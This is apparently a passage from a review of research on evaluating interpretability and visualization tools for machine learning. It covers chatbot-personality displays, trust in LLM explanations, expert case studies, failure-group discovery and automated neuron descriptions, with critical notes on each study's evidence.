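
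Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display of a language model's internals on people who weren't specialists. It estimates a chatbot's personality from the instructions a user writes for it. For a trait such as empathy, the researchers had a model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result, $\mathbf{b}$, is a direction in the space of activations. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations at the end of the user's instructions, the score for the trait is

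$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

which measures how far $\mathbf{a}$ extends in the direction of $\mathbf{b}$. With $\mathbf{a}$ = (3, 4) and $\mathbf{b}$ = (0, 2), for example, the score is 8/2 = 4. A circular chart shows the scores for eight pairs of opposite traits.

Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, and 42 of them saw the chart. Those 42 rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they revised their instructions about as often as the 38 who didn't see it (1.64 versions on average, against 1.58), and the two groups' final chatbots had similar traits. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

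People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more at the end than those who didn't (5.60 versus 5.13, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The group that saw the chart already had somewhat higher trust before seeing it, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups.

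Participants predicted their chatbot's traits before seeing any scores, and they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. These errors are the main argument for such a display, but the study didn't ask for predictions again afterwards, so nobody knows whether the chart taught people anything. The researchers also compared the predictions only with the scores, not with what the chatbots later said.

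One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing them, and then caught it giving false information. The chart may have been a useful warning, but the score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, was the least reliable of the eight. In the researchers' own check, the trait level they had requested explained only 34% of the variation in this score, compared with 73–90% for traits such as empathy and formality.

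### Explanations that persuade

A display can also make people accept a model's mistakes. The largest recent experiments on this use written explanations instead of diagrams. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

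| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues write that the reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That describes the one-sided arguments fairly well, but the reasoning helped people accept right answers, though it barely changed how often they rejected wrong ones. They also write in the introduction that both increased "false trust" compared with showing nothing. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that share was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so even the gap between the best overall accuracy (60.4%)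 and the worst (53.8%) could be due to chance.

The arguments for and against did best at getting people to reject wrong answers, which makes sense because they gave people a reason to doubt. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, similarly recommends making users answer a question, such as why the AI might be wrong, before they can go on. It also cites an experiment in which people dealt best with an AI's mistakes when they had the explanations they liked and trusted least.

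People can also like explanations that don't affect their trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people checked factual claims with an AI's help. They rated two kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but neither kind affected their trust or confidence. Many visual analytics papers evaluate a tool by asking users whether they like it, so these evaluations reveal little about whether the tool helps them.

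### Expert case studies and laboratory tests

Visualization researchers have good reasons to rely on case studies with experts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes DQNViz and DRLViz as debugging aids for experts, so testing them on the general public wouldn't show much about how well they serve that purpose. Few people have the right expertise, and real debugging can take days. Nobody knows in advance what the fault is, so researchers can't count how many participants find it. An expert may also know things about a model that no laboratory task would reveal.

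Xing and colleagues argue more generally that people have knowledge that narrows the search for a good model, and that interactive displays let them apply it. Their survey counts actions that the tools' own developers reported. They say it provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, but it doesn't measure whether those actions improved the models, or whether the same people would have done as well with a few ordinary charts. Developers whose tools didn't help are also less likely to have published papers about them.

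Experts who helped to design a tool are poor judges of it, because they know which patterns it is meant to reveal and the designers built it around problems they raised. A somewhat better test isn't hard to arrange. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) recruited two experts who had no part in the project and gave them set questions, such as which features mattered most in the model. Tests like this can reveal faults that designers no longer notice. In *FINCH* (2025), every participant was experienced in machine learning, yet all of them struggled with the chart of how features interact, and only three eventually felt that they understood it.

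Even outsiders may want to use a tool that leaves them unsure why a model made its prediction. All three people who evaluated *XALIGN* (2026), which displays the features that drive a prediction, strongly agreed that they would use it for other data. But only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure.

Laboratory tests have the opposite weakness. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves so that nobody could use knowledge of the subject, but an expert debugging a network uses such knowledge all the time. Their results show how people read heatmaps without any other information. An engineer who also knows the data, can run the model again and has a week to work on the problem might do much better, or might be better at inventing plausible explanations.

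*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to combining the two approaches. Its tool, SetMLVis, compares models that find objects in photographs. It draws a bar for each combination of models that made the same detection, so a user can click on, say, the cars that only models A and B found. Eight computer science students did five tasks with SetMLVis and with FiftyOne, a popular tool without these bars, and had five minutes for each task.

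The eight participants completed 35 of the 40 tasks correctly with SetMLVis and 26 with FiftyOne. The biggest difference was in finding a pattern in one model's false detections, which all eight did with SetMLVis and four did with FiftyOne. Using SetMLVis, three participants found the two models that shared the most detections. None did with FiftyOne, where they would have had to count by hand.

The test gives p = 0.004, but it treats nine differences between the tools as independent when they come from only eight people. Panavas and colleagues acknowledge that they needed more participants according to a corrected calculation. Two of them also judged which answers were right, and some of the tasks suited the new bars especially well. Still, the tasks resemble real work, and the tools were otherwise similar enough that the bars probably made the difference. Manifold also compares models by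 their outputs, so a similar trial of it would be easy to run.

### Programs that find the failing groups

Manifold's users had to select suspicious cases themselves until a later version grouped cases by their errors. Newer programs group images by content as well as by error, so the images in a group should have something in common besides being hard for the model. These programs don't need labels such as "snow" or "night", and users don't have to guess in advance where the model fails, which is an advantage over looking through a display by hand when there are many unlabelled photographs.

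The user still has to describe what a group has in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and ran two such programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of photograph they thought the network failed on. For comparison, some of the groups were random samples of the network's errors.

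The researchers then found more photographs that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the network's accuracy on that object in general. For example, if the network recognised 70% of trains but only 45% of trains in tunnels, "trains in tunnels" would count as correct.

By this measure, 35% of the descriptions based on random errors were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Some samples contained as few as 15 photographs, so some individual verdicts are probably wrong, though this shouldn't favour either program.

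Descriptions that fitted their groups well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for all the groups from the two programs. This is because the programs look for errors. Suppose the network recognises 140 of 200 photographs of trains at night, or 70%, the same rate as for trains in general. A program could pick 20 photographs from the 60 failures. They would all show trains at night, and a user would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network has trouble with trains at night.

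People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three students described each one, and for groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave the same description only a quarter of the time and three different descriptions 30% of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from this disagreement by discussing several candidate descriptions. Testing them all would be better still, and a program can do most of the testing.

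Several of the students wanted to see the network's results on more photographs before deciding. An interactive display suits this well. *VibE* (2025) presents one for inspecting failing groups. Everyone in its case study compared photographs on which the model did badly with ones on which it did well. In the train example, that comparison would have shown the 140 successes. The evidence for *VibE* is again case studies and expert feedback, so it isn't known how many wrong conclusions the display prevents.

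### Language models that describe neurons

Scale becomes a problem even sooner for displays of single neurons. The largest feature network that Anthropic trained for its attribution graphs in 2025 had 30 million features. At one minute per feature, a person working full time would need about 250 years to look at them all.

Language models can do this much faster. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) recounts that in 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron and described what the neuron seemed to respond to. Researchers have since applied similar methods to features and whole circuits. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) adds a loop in which AI agents propose a description, test it and refine it. DRLViz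 users did the same by hand when they checked a memory "flag" in several games, but they could manage only a few.

A common way to check a description is to test whether someone who has read it can predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new examples. This is slow work for people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to work out what two features of an image network responded to (tree branches and bodies of water), then rated how strongly parts of ten images would activate each feature. The two features took them 25 minutes on average.

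Researchers therefore often let a language model do the checking too. *ConSim* (2025) uses one in place of a person to predict a classifier's answers from an explanation. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* (2026) reports a problem with such stand-ins. If a film review is obviously positive, a language model can predict, without using the explanation, that a classifier will call it positive. The explanation then gets credit for a prediction it didn't help make. Running the same test without the explanation would show how much the explanation adds. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about a related problem, shortcuts in the data that researchers use to evaluate automatic explanations.

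People are still useful as an independent check. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) presents a way to choose which inputs human raters should see, which cut the cost of labelling about 30-fold. The strongest responses aren't enough to test a description. If a neuron responds strongly to dogs and more weakly to cats and foxes, its top examples will all be dogs, and the description "dogs" will look perfect until someone checks the weaker responses.

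It also helps to know the subject. Patel and colleagues' automatic labels were too coarse to show the steps of a model's arithmetic, and it took people who already knew those steps to notice. Even when a neuron has a good description, users have to change the neuron to find out whether the network uses it, as they do with an agent's memory cells.
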